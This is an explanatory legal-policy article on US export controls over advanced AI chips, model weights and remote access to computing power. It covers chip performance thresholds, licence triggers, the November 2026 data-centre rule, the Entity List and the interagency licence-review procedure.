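# Export controls on advanced AI chips and model weights: licensing, review and legal challenge

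## Basic terms: chips, weights, exports and licences

Export controls are laws that forbid or set conditions on sending specified goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey 2021) dates the modern American system to 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment. Since October 2022 that system has also covered the chips that companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). American officials have since tried to extend it to trained models and to renting computing power across borders, with less settled results.

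Suppose a company in California sells a server to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. The server holds eight H100s, chips that Nvidia designs for training and running AI models. The seller is the exporter, and the Malaysian operator, which receives the server, is the consignee. The operator will install it alongside many others and rent out time on them. One customer is a software company headquartered in Shanghai, whose engineers will log in over the internet. That company is the remote user. The exporter must itself determine whether the sale needs a licence. If it does, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs controls on items with civilian and military uses, decides on the application together with other departments.

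Arrangements like this one became common in the early 2020s. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened controls on sales to China. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in nearby countries.

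### Why governments control chips and weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) justified the chip controls by saying that the chips make possible weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, high-tech surveillance, and AI models that improve the design and use of all of these. It wrote that China was seeking such chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) takes thousands of advanced chips running for weeks or months, and serving it to many users takes large numbers of additional chips. Chips are also convenient to control because only a few firms can design and make the best ones, and they are physical objects that have to be shipped.

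Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture together make up the entire functioning model. Weights are stored as a computer file, so anyone who copies the file gets the result of the training without paying for it, though they still need some chips to run the model.

The standing objection to such controls is that foreign suppliers may offer substitutes. Fergusson and colleagues point out that a control may then fail, and American firms lose sales for nothing. After the first chip rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and meant to keep its own as focused as possible. The objection is stronger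 when the substitutes are better, and their quality can change from one chip generation to the next.

### The statute and the regulations

Under the US Constitution, Congress regulates foreign commerce, and it has delegated part of that power to the executive. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) delegates control over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. Its predecessor lapsed in 2001. According to Fergusson and colleagues, the controls survived the next seventeen years only because presidents declared a national emergency and invoked a separate statute on emergency economic powers. ECRA has no expiry date. The State Department licenses munitions, the Treasury Department administers sanctions, and the Defense Department evaluates applications that the licensing departments refer to it.

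The detailed rules under ECRA are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes. Five parts of the EAR matter most for AI chips. Part 734 sets out which items and activities the regulations cover. Part 774 contains the control list, and part 742 sets licence requirements for the items on it. Part 744 adds requirements that depend on the use or the user, and part 740 lists the exceptions.

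The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has often changed these parts by interim final rule, which it issues without first publishing a proposal and opens to public comment afterwards. When companies complained about the speed of the October 2022 rule, BIS answered that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers that long to stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. Since November 2026, following an executive order, BIS has used "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in its rules instead of "AI".

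An exporter has obligations under these regulations only if its item or activity is "subject to the EAR". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers everything in the United States, including goods in transit, everything of US origin wherever it is, and many foreign-made goods with controlled American content. The usual threshold for that content is 25 per cent of the goods' value, or 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations, such as Cuba and Iran, and for some items any amount suffices. The EAR generally do not apply to published software and technology, such as a program that its owner has made available to the public, for instance on an open website, without restricting its further spread. An item that is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence.

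### Exports, reexports, transfers and deemed exports

The sale from California to Malaysia is an **export**, a shipment or transmission out of the United States. If the Malaysian operator later sends the server to Vietnam, that is a **reexport**, and US law governs it even though no American takes part. If the server stays in Malaysia but passes to another company, or the operator puts it to a different use, that is an **in-country transfer**. The EAR treat a shipment routed through a third country as an export to its final destination.

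A **deemed export** occurs, without anything crossing a border, when somebody in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, broadly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco reads controlled source code, her employer has exported it to India, because the EAR assign the export to the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "release" more narrowly than contact, as an inspection that reveals the technology or source code, or an oral or written exchange of it. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer executes and people can barely read.

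The definition of an export also excludes sending or storing unclassified technology or software under end-to-end encryption, as long as no third party gets the means of decryption, the encryption meets or equals federal standards, and nobody deliberately stores the data in a country under a US arms embargo.

### Goods made abroad with American technology

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but a factory in Taiwan makes it. The **foreign direct product rules** bring such goods under US law even if they never enter the United States. The version for advanced computing applies to a chip that falls under one of the listed codes for advanced chips and computers and meets either of two conditions. The first is that the chip is the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, such as controlled design software. The second is that the chip comes from a plant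 that is, or has a major component that is, the direct product of listed American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Chip factories around the world depend on American tools, so the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip. The eight H100s would be subject to the EAR even if the Taiwanese factory had shipped them straight to Malaysia.

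The rule applies to any destination worldwide. BIS kept that scope in November 2026 when it removed most of the regulation that had introduced it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A German case shows how far such rules extend. Two German subsidiaries of Robert Bosch produced sensors and automotive software in plants whose major components were direct products of American technology or software. Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users. A related foreign direct product rule, first issued in 2020, therefore required American export licences for these products, which Bosch did not have. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS imposed a civil penalty of about $36 million in June 2026 and partly blamed a compliance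 team too small to deal with the new rule.

### What a licence is and what triggers one

The **control list** (formally the Commerce Control List) gives each listed item an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Advanced chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Some products with other ECCNs, such as certain encryption hardware, are classified in a paragraph ending in ".z" if they reach the same performance. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99 and usually need no licence.

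A **licence** is BIS's permission for a particular transaction or set of transactions. A **licence exception** allows any exporter who meets its published conditions to ship without applying. BIS assesses each application under a review policy. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant shows strong reason to approve. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption either way. The October 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for AI chips going to China and a presumption of approval for many other destinations.

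The most familiar trigger for a licence requirement is the combination of item and destination. BIS sorts destinations into country groups, and the chip rules repeatedly refer to **Country Group D:5**, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Macau is not in the group, so the rules name it separately. The chip controls also take corporate ownership into account. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country is treated as a D:5 buyer even when it takes delivery elsewhere.

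An **end-use control** requires a licence because of how an item will be used. Parts for a supercomputer in China have needed one since 2022, and the November 2026 rule adds a control on data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that, under this new control, the Malaysian operator may need authorisation for chips already installed in its racks if it takes on different customers.

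An **end-user control** depends on who receives the export. The main instrument is the Entity List, which names foreign parties. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. BIS can also require a licence for named transactions without publishing a rule, by sending a company an **is-informed letter**.

### Measuring a chip

BIS classifies AI chips largely by their total processing performance (TPP):

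TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Multiplying the speed by the bit length offsets this gain, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score at both lengths. The H100 performs at most about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second on dense data, a figure that excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and the eight-chip server's is about 126,700.

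The November 2026 rule on data centres has a threshold of 12 million TPP, which by this calculation is about 758 H100s, or 95 such servers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750 H100s. TPP measures only arithmetic performance, but a chip's usefulness also depends on how quickly it can fetch data from memory. High-bandwidth memory has its own entry on the control list, 3A090.c.

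### A chip, a copy of the weights, access to a hosted model

Debates about AI exports often run these together, although the recipient gets something different in each case.

A chip is in one place at a time, so its seller no longer has it after the sale, and an inspector can in principle go and count it. But a customer who rents a chip's computing power receives neither the chip nor any controlled software. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computational capacity was a service outside the EAR.

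Someone who sends a copy of a model's weights still has the original. The recipient can run the model without supervision, retrain it and pass it on, and nobody can take the copy back. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the control list had a code for certain weights, ECCN 4E091, but BIS never enforced it.

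A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and users receive only the model's answers. The provider can cut off access at any time, as Anthropic did for all users of two of its models after a Commerce Department order in June 2026. Whether such access counts as an export is disputed. The Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange of a prompt and a reply as a release.

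The categories can also combine. The Shanghai company could train its own model on the rented servers in Malaysia and then download the weights. This would bring into China a model trained on several thousand chips without any of the chips entering the country.

### Timeline

- **7 October 2022:** BIS releases its first controls on advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them.
- **October 2023:** BIS rewrites the chip entry on the control list and extends the licence requirement to more countries, effective 17 November.
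- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework for chips and certain model weights.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS announces that it is rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, and stops short of removing the text from the regulations.
- **15 January 2026:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
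- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department directs Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.
- **19 November 2026:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes effect, controlling remote access to chips and formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule.

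## Which transfers of chips and computing power need a licence

The Californian seller with eight H100s has five things to check: how powerful the chip is, where it is going, where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, what the buyer will use it for, and whether anyone in the deal is on a government list. The controls on advanced computing apply only to chips above certain performance levels. For those chips, any one of the other four factors can make a licence necessary. The Entity List can also block sales of much weaker products.

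### The chip's performance

BIS's first chip rule, issued in October 2022, covered chips that scored 4,800 or more on the scale BIS now calls TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800, which had the same computing power but a link of 400 gigabytes per second, and sold it in China without a licence.

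A year later, BIS dropped link speed from the test and added a measure called performance density, so that buyers could not assemble the same computing power from a larger number of small chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only the parts of the chip made with advanced (non-planar) transistors. A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter category, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.67, so it falls under 3A090.a even though its TPP is less than half of 4,800. A lower category, 3A090.b, starts at a TPP of 2,400 for all but the least dense chips, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more.

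The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and its TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 put it just outside both categories. BIS imposed a licence requirement on it anyway in April 2025, by writing to Nvidia.

### The destination

The 2022 rule applied to China, and BIS soon added Macau. The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to every country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. Mondaq lists Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Egypt among the countries covered. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the total at about 40. Malaysia was not covered, so until November 2026 the eight H100s could go to a Malaysian buyer without a licence if nothing else in the deal required one.

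The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have replaced this list with a worldwide licence requirement and three tiers of countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could have received chips under a licence exception. For most other countries, BIS would have presumed approval up to a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s per country. China and the other arms-embargoed countries would have faced a presumption of denial.

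Under a separate exception for small buyers, each consignee could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large data-centre companies could apply for a general authorisation. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could get one for sites around the world if it kept at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. Other companies could get an authorisation limited to specified places and a specified size.

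BIS never enforced any of this. The November 2026 rule removed the tiers, the exceptions for allies and small orders, the data-centre authorisations and the code for model weights. According to the National Law Review, the rule kept an exception for companies that develop, make or store advanced chips and servers, as well as an older authorisation programme for trusted users.

In place of the worldwide requirement, BIS added five countries to the existing list: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It judged that each presented an unacceptable risk of chips being diverted to buyers who could not lawfully receive them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions on governments that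 tolerate evasion and to lower their status in the export control system.

The eight H100s therefore now need a licence for Malaysia, whoever will use them, because the operator is a Malaysian company. An American cloud company could receive the same server at its own data centre in Malaysia without one. The exemption covers an ultimate consignee or end user that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. An exporter that uses the exemption must report to BIS every month. According to the National Law Review, the report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product's classification, name and TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS allowed 30 days to complete delivery under the old rules for goods already in transit when the rule took effect.

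Law firms disagree about whether the rule also created a requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a new UAE requirement, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain pre-approved entities. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as restoring earlier requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and BIS's summary lists only the five countries.

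The requirement certainly predates November 2026, since the 2023 rule covered the Emirates. On 10 July 2026, Combs (2026), in *US to 'significantly upgrade' UAE's export status in recognition of defence partnership*, reported a change in their export status. Three days later, Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, wrote that the change opened the way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips and other technology without a licence. The most likely explanation is that the July measure lifted the old requirement for at least some buyers, and that the November rule then restored a version of it that allows for pre-approved buyers.

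### The headquarters of the buyer and its parent

The headquarters test has applied to sales anywhere in the world since November 2023. Section 744.23 of the EAR requires a licence if the chips are "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

Many companies apparently took "for an entity" to mean only the party that receives the chips. In November 2026 BIS wrote that the phrase had always included a Chinese company that bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or that is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre that holds them. BIS defines "primary" use as more than 50 per cent of the total computing power. It advised companies that had broken the requirement under this reading to report themselves.

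BIS set no minimum size for this reading. Suppose the Malaysian operator had bought 100 H100s in 2024, and the seller knew that the Shanghai company would rent 60 of them. According to BIS, the sale would have needed a licence, even though 100 chips are far below the same rule's threshold for data centres.

### Data centres that serve restricted customers

The largest change in November 2026 was a new end-use control, section 744.24. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and the associated software and technology, if the sender has "knowledge" that they are destined for certain data centres. The control applies to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the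 sum of the TPP of all the covered chips or computers in a group. The control does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

This requirement, unlike the one for the five countries, has no exemption for American companies. WilmerHale points out that it covers data centres run by US-headquartered companies. An American cloud provider in Malaysia can therefore import servers without a destination licence but still need a licence because of its customers.

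Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The November rule requires the seller to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or is unable to answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. The seller can overcome the presumption by resolving the doubt before it ships, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The licence requirement itself depends on where a company is headquartered, but the seller must also ask about control, which would cover a company based in Singapore with a controlling shareholder in China.

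**Access through an intermediary.** BIS gave the word "for" a wide meaning here too. The control covers a data centre whose customer comes from an unrestricted country and trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. A Singaporean developer that rents 1,000 H100s to build a model under contract for a Chinese bank is an obvious case. Read literally, the control also covers a developer that trains a model for the general market and later supplies it to a Chinese customer. On that reading, the data centre would have to know who its customer sells to as well as who owns that customer.

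**Changes after delivery.** A change of use counts as an in-country transfer, so an owner or operator whose data centre later crosses the threshold needs a licence even if it took no part in the original import. Anyone who ships covered items without a licence must therefore warn the recipient in writing that such a change would require one, and keep a record of the warning.

The usual allowance for a small share of American content does not apply to foreign products that contain covered US-origin chips. If a Taiwanese manufacturer builds a server around these chips, anyone who passes it on with knowledge of a prohibited use needs a licence, however small the chips' share of the server's value.

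**Recommender systems.** A data centre may exceed the threshold without a licence if it provides the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, the programs that rank products in an online shop or videos in a feed. The exception excludes any system that does anything else, is designed or used to generate new text, images, audio, video or software, or incorporates a generative model. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s in Thailand to rank its listings, but the exception would not apply if the ranking system also wrote product descriptions. Whoever relies on the exception must report to BIS the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks performed.

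**Existing operations.** Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This part of the rule is hard to follow because, as WilmerHale observes, BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose, though it presumably means the 12,000,000 threshold. The firm also notes that BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would exempt an operator from if its chips and customers have not changed.

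Exporters can use a licence exception only if BIS provides one. BIS reviews licence applications case by case. It can also impose a licence requirement by sending an exporter an "is-informed" letter.

### How many chips reach the threshold

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, but fewer chips of a newer type. Nvidia lists the B200, the H100's successor, at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second on dense data. At 4 bits the speed doubles, so the product of speed and bit length stays the same.

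| Chip | Calculation of TPP | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

BIS set the threshold in TPP, so the number of chips needed to reach it will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold. TPP is a rate, and the definition of aggregate TPP doesn't account for how long the chips are used. A customer that uses 800 H100s for a week therefore exceeds the threshold, while one that uses 700 for a year does not.

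The count covers only the computing power that restricted customers can access, so a data centre with 20,000 chips may rent 700 H100s to the Shanghai company without exceeding the limit. It is less clear whether several such customers count together. Law firms describe the test as access for "companies", which suggests that two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would be combined, but the explanation BIS published with the rule refers to access for "an entity". A cautious operator would combine the customers' totals.

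If the Malaysian operator divides the Shanghai company's chips between two sites, with 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Kuala Lumpur, each site provides 6,332,800 TPP, a little over half the threshold. Together they provide 12,665,600, which exceeds it. The combined total counts only if the sites are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. If the Shanghai company can run one training job across both sites, they almost certainly count as one. If the sites have separate networks and customers log in to each separately, neither exceeds the threshold.

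Even if the operator splits the chips between sites, the original sale may still have required a licence. Suppose each site has 500 H100s and the Shanghai company uses 80 per cent of them. The company is then the primary remote user at both sites, and under BIS's reading of section 744.23, the original sale required a licence if the seller knew of the arrangement. Splitting the chips therefore helps only an operator with enough other customers. Any new chips for either site need a licence whoever uses them, because Malaysia is now a listed destination.

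### Chips that foundries make for other companies

A company can also obtain advanced chips by designing them and ordering them from a foundry, a factory that manufactures other firms' designs. The foundry may not know what the chip is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) therefore requires foundries and packagers (companies that assemble and test finished chips) to presume that a logic chip made with advanced production methods is a 3A090.a data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise.

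One way to do so was to show that the designer was "approved" or "authorised". Designers apply to BIS for approved status, and an interdepartmental committee decides. Authorised status was a temporary arrangement for designers from Taiwan and some friendly countries. A foundry or an approved packager could also vouch for the characteristics of the finished chip.

The November 2026 rule closes that last route for designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five newly listed countries. The National Law Review advises foundries to check each design customer's location and its ultimate parent's headquarters, because either is enough for the rule to apply. The rule also requires a licence to transfer certain advanced 3A090.a chips to any destination if they were made for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised.

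Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who must apply for approval because Israel is outside the groups of countries whose companies can be authorised. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers eligible for authorised status until 31 December 2026 to apply. After that date, BIS may treat applicants as authorised for 180 days. BIS expected the extension to add only about 20 approved designers.

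### Listed parties and their affiliates

The last check is whether any party to the transfer is on the Entity List, a supplement to part 744 of the EAR. The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, and the State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, take part. The committee may list a foreign party if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts, that the party has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. It can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The party normally learns of its listing when BIS publishes it.

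Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. Most entries cover everything subject to the EAR, so an American seller would need a licence to send the listed company an office printer. The requirement applies when the listed party is the purchaser, an intermediate or ultimate consignee, or the end user.

For years a listing covered only the company it named. A subsidiary was a separate legal person, so a listed parent was only a warning sign for the exporter to investigate. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule, usually called the Affiliates Rule, that extended the restrictions to any foreign company that one or more listed parties own by 50 per cent or more. Indirect and combined holdings count. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a Malaysian data centre and another owns 25 per cent, their combined 55 per cent puts the data centre under the same restrictions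 as its owners, even though its name appears on no list. The rule required an exporter that could not establish the percentage to resolve the question or apply for a licence.

Six weeks later, after a trade agreement between the United States and China, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. The 50 per cent test was due to return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again. An exporter whose customer has a listed shareholder needs to check the current text of part 744 to see whether BIS extended the suspension. If it did, the shareholder is only a warning sign, though the separate test of headquarters and ultimate parent still applies to advanced chips.

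### Industry's objections and the government's answer

The November rule took effect on publication, and BIS is taking comments until mid-January 2027. Most objections so far have come from law firms that advise chip sellers and data centres. The government's answer is in the explanation that accompanied the rule and in a short press release.

One objection is that BIS may lack the power to regulate remote access, given its earlier advice that cloud computing was outside the EAR. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that advice to a January 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed the legislation. Congress has not passed the bill.

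The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Chinese companies already could not buy the chips, and the rule stops them from renting the same computing power. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) likewise presents the rule as aligning remote access with the controls on physical shipments. It makes much the same military case as was made for the 2023 chip controls, but applies it to rented computing power wherever the chips are.

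This answer is more convincing for new shipments than for chips already abroad. When a seller ships a server knowing that a restricted customer will use it, BIS is regulating an export according to its use, as it has long done. When an operator takes on a new customer for chips already abroad, nothing is shipped, so BIS has to rely on the definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of use within the same country. Whether renting the same chip to a different company counts as such a change is open to argument.

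The objection to BIS's account of what its earlier rules covered seems even stronger. The National Law Review complains that BIS has made the ban on renting computing power to Chinese companies retroactive to 2023, although that year's rule did not expressly mention providing it as a service. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". BIS replies that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to the companies that receive the chips.

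This reply has some merit. The 2009 and 2014 opinions concerned the service, while the 2023 wording concerned the sale of chips "for" somebody, so BIS could rely on that wording without contradicting the opinions. BIS was also already addressing remote access in January 2026, when its conditions for selling certain chips to China required the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised parties from logging in (Federal Register, 2026). But a company that read section 744.23 in 2024 would not have found the 50 per cent test there, and it could have known of two published opinions that seemed to permit its business. BIS is now inviting such companies to report themselves as violators.

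Other complaints concern the rule's burden and scope. Holland & Knight foresees a significant new burden for the whole supply chain, from chip designers to cloud providers. WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule would have exempted small orders of more than twice that amount from licensing. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the older one limited what one buyer could receive in a year and the new one limits what restricted customers can use at one time. A data centre with no such customers can ignore the new limit once it has documented who its customers are. BIS can also point to the exemptions for recommender systems and for American companies in the five countries.

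BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

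## How a licence application is decided

Since November 2026 the Californian seller has needed a licence to send its eight H100s to Malaysia. It applies online to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and describes the goods, their intended use and the parties to the sale. *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on processing applications, limits a licence to the items, uses and parties that the applicant disclosed. If the applicant concealed a material fact, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it. If the seller knew that the Shanghai company would rent the server and left this out, its shipment would probably count as unlicensed.

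### From filing to recommendation

BIS starts counting days when it registers the application in its processing system. Within nine days it checks the classification, asks for anything missing, and either decides the case itself or refers it to other departments. It also considers each party's reliability and reviews any available intelligence. If the sale needs no licence, BIS tells the seller and returns the application.

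The Defense, State and Energy Departments may review any application, though each can tell BIS that it does not need to see certain types. The AI chip controls fall under "regional stability", which is among the main concerns of both Defense and State. Energy concentrates on nuclear items. Each department has 30 days from the referral to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the supporting provisions. If a department sends no recommendation in time, BIS assumes that it has no objection.

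When the departments agree, BIS either issues the licence or notifies the applicant that it intends to deny the application. An applicant who receives a notice of intent to deny has 20 days to respond.

### When the departments disagree

*Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995) sets out the procedure for disagreements, and BIS has copied that procedure into the EAR. It has three levels below the president, each with its own deadline.

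| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Each department for itself | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair alone | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
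| Time to appeal to the president | | 5 | 90 |

The stages add up to exactly 90 days, the period within which the government must decide an application or refer it to the president.

The chair of the Operating Committee, a Commerce Department civil servant, considers the recommendations of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy but is not bound by them, and can approve a sale that Defense, State and Energy all oppose. Any of them can then appeal to the Advisory Committee, where an assistant secretary from each of the four departments has one vote. A tie leaves the chair's decision in place, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, which Mi-Yong Kim wrote in 2021 after six years as the Operating Committee's chair.

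Overturning the chair takes three votes out of four. Suppose the chair approves the Malaysian sale and Defense appeals. If State sides with Defense and Energy sides with Commerce, the vote is 2–2 and the approval stands. If Energy also sides with Defense, the approval is overturned 3–1. The losing department can appeal to the Review Board, where the secretaries of the four departments vote, and then to the president. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the CIA sit on the board without a vote.

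A department's appeal from the Operating Committee must come from an official whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent, or from someone acting in such a post. Later appeals must come from the head of the department. These requirements probably help to explain why so few cases reach the later stages. Kim writes that about 1 per cent of applications traditionally reached the Operating Committee, and that 5 to 10 per cent of its decisions went on to the Advisory Committee. With 38,000 applications a year, that would be about 380 cases at the Operating Committee and 19 to 38 at the Advisory Committee.

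Congress has made an exception to the chair's authority. Under section 4822 of the U.S. Code, the Operating Committee may decide cases by majority vote if they concern emerging or foundational technology, commercial communication satellites, or the hottest parts of jet engines, so three departments can outvote Commerce at the first level. The exception probably does not cover AI chips, because ECRA has a separate procedure for identifying "emerging technology" and the January 2026 rule on chips for China instead cites the statute's general licensing powers. The chair would therefore probably decide an application for H200s, the chips at the centre of that rule.

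In 2021, some members of Congress proposed an amendment that, by Kim's account, would have let any one agency's view dominate, because they believed that Commerce routinely ignored Defense. Kim replies that the chair departed from Defense's recommendation only when the facts or the regulations did not support a denial. She is defending her own decisions, and outsiders cannot check them because the committee meets in private. Even the applicant learns the outcome but not the details of the debate.

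The procedure also has limited legal protection. ECRA contains only a "sense of Congress", a non-binding statement of opinion, that export controls should be consistent with the executive order's procedures. Under its own terms, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters by the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly describes the order as codified by ECRA.

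### Deadlines and actual processing times

When counting the 90 days, BIS leaves out the time an applicant takes to answer questions and the time taken by a properly requested pre-licence check on the buyer. It also leaves out time spent obtaining assurances from a foreign government or holding consultations that an international arrangement requires.

Section 4815 of the U.S. Code, *Administration of export controls*, contains another sense of Congress that BIS should make its best efforts to decide applications within about 30 days, but the interagency timetable allows 39 days just to collect the departments' recommendations.

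In fiscal 2023 BIS processed 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days and denied 2 per cent of them, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). It approved 85 per cent, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. BIS presumably returned the other 13 per cent without a decision, for instance because they were incomplete or needed no licence.

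The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports processing about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, down by roughly a fifth, and describes this work as expeditious. The US-China Business Council (2026), an association of American companies that do business in China, says the average processing time had risen to 62 days, a figure it took from BIS's annual reports. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), gives the same average and attributes the delays partly to the loss of about 20 per cent of the Commerce Department's staff.

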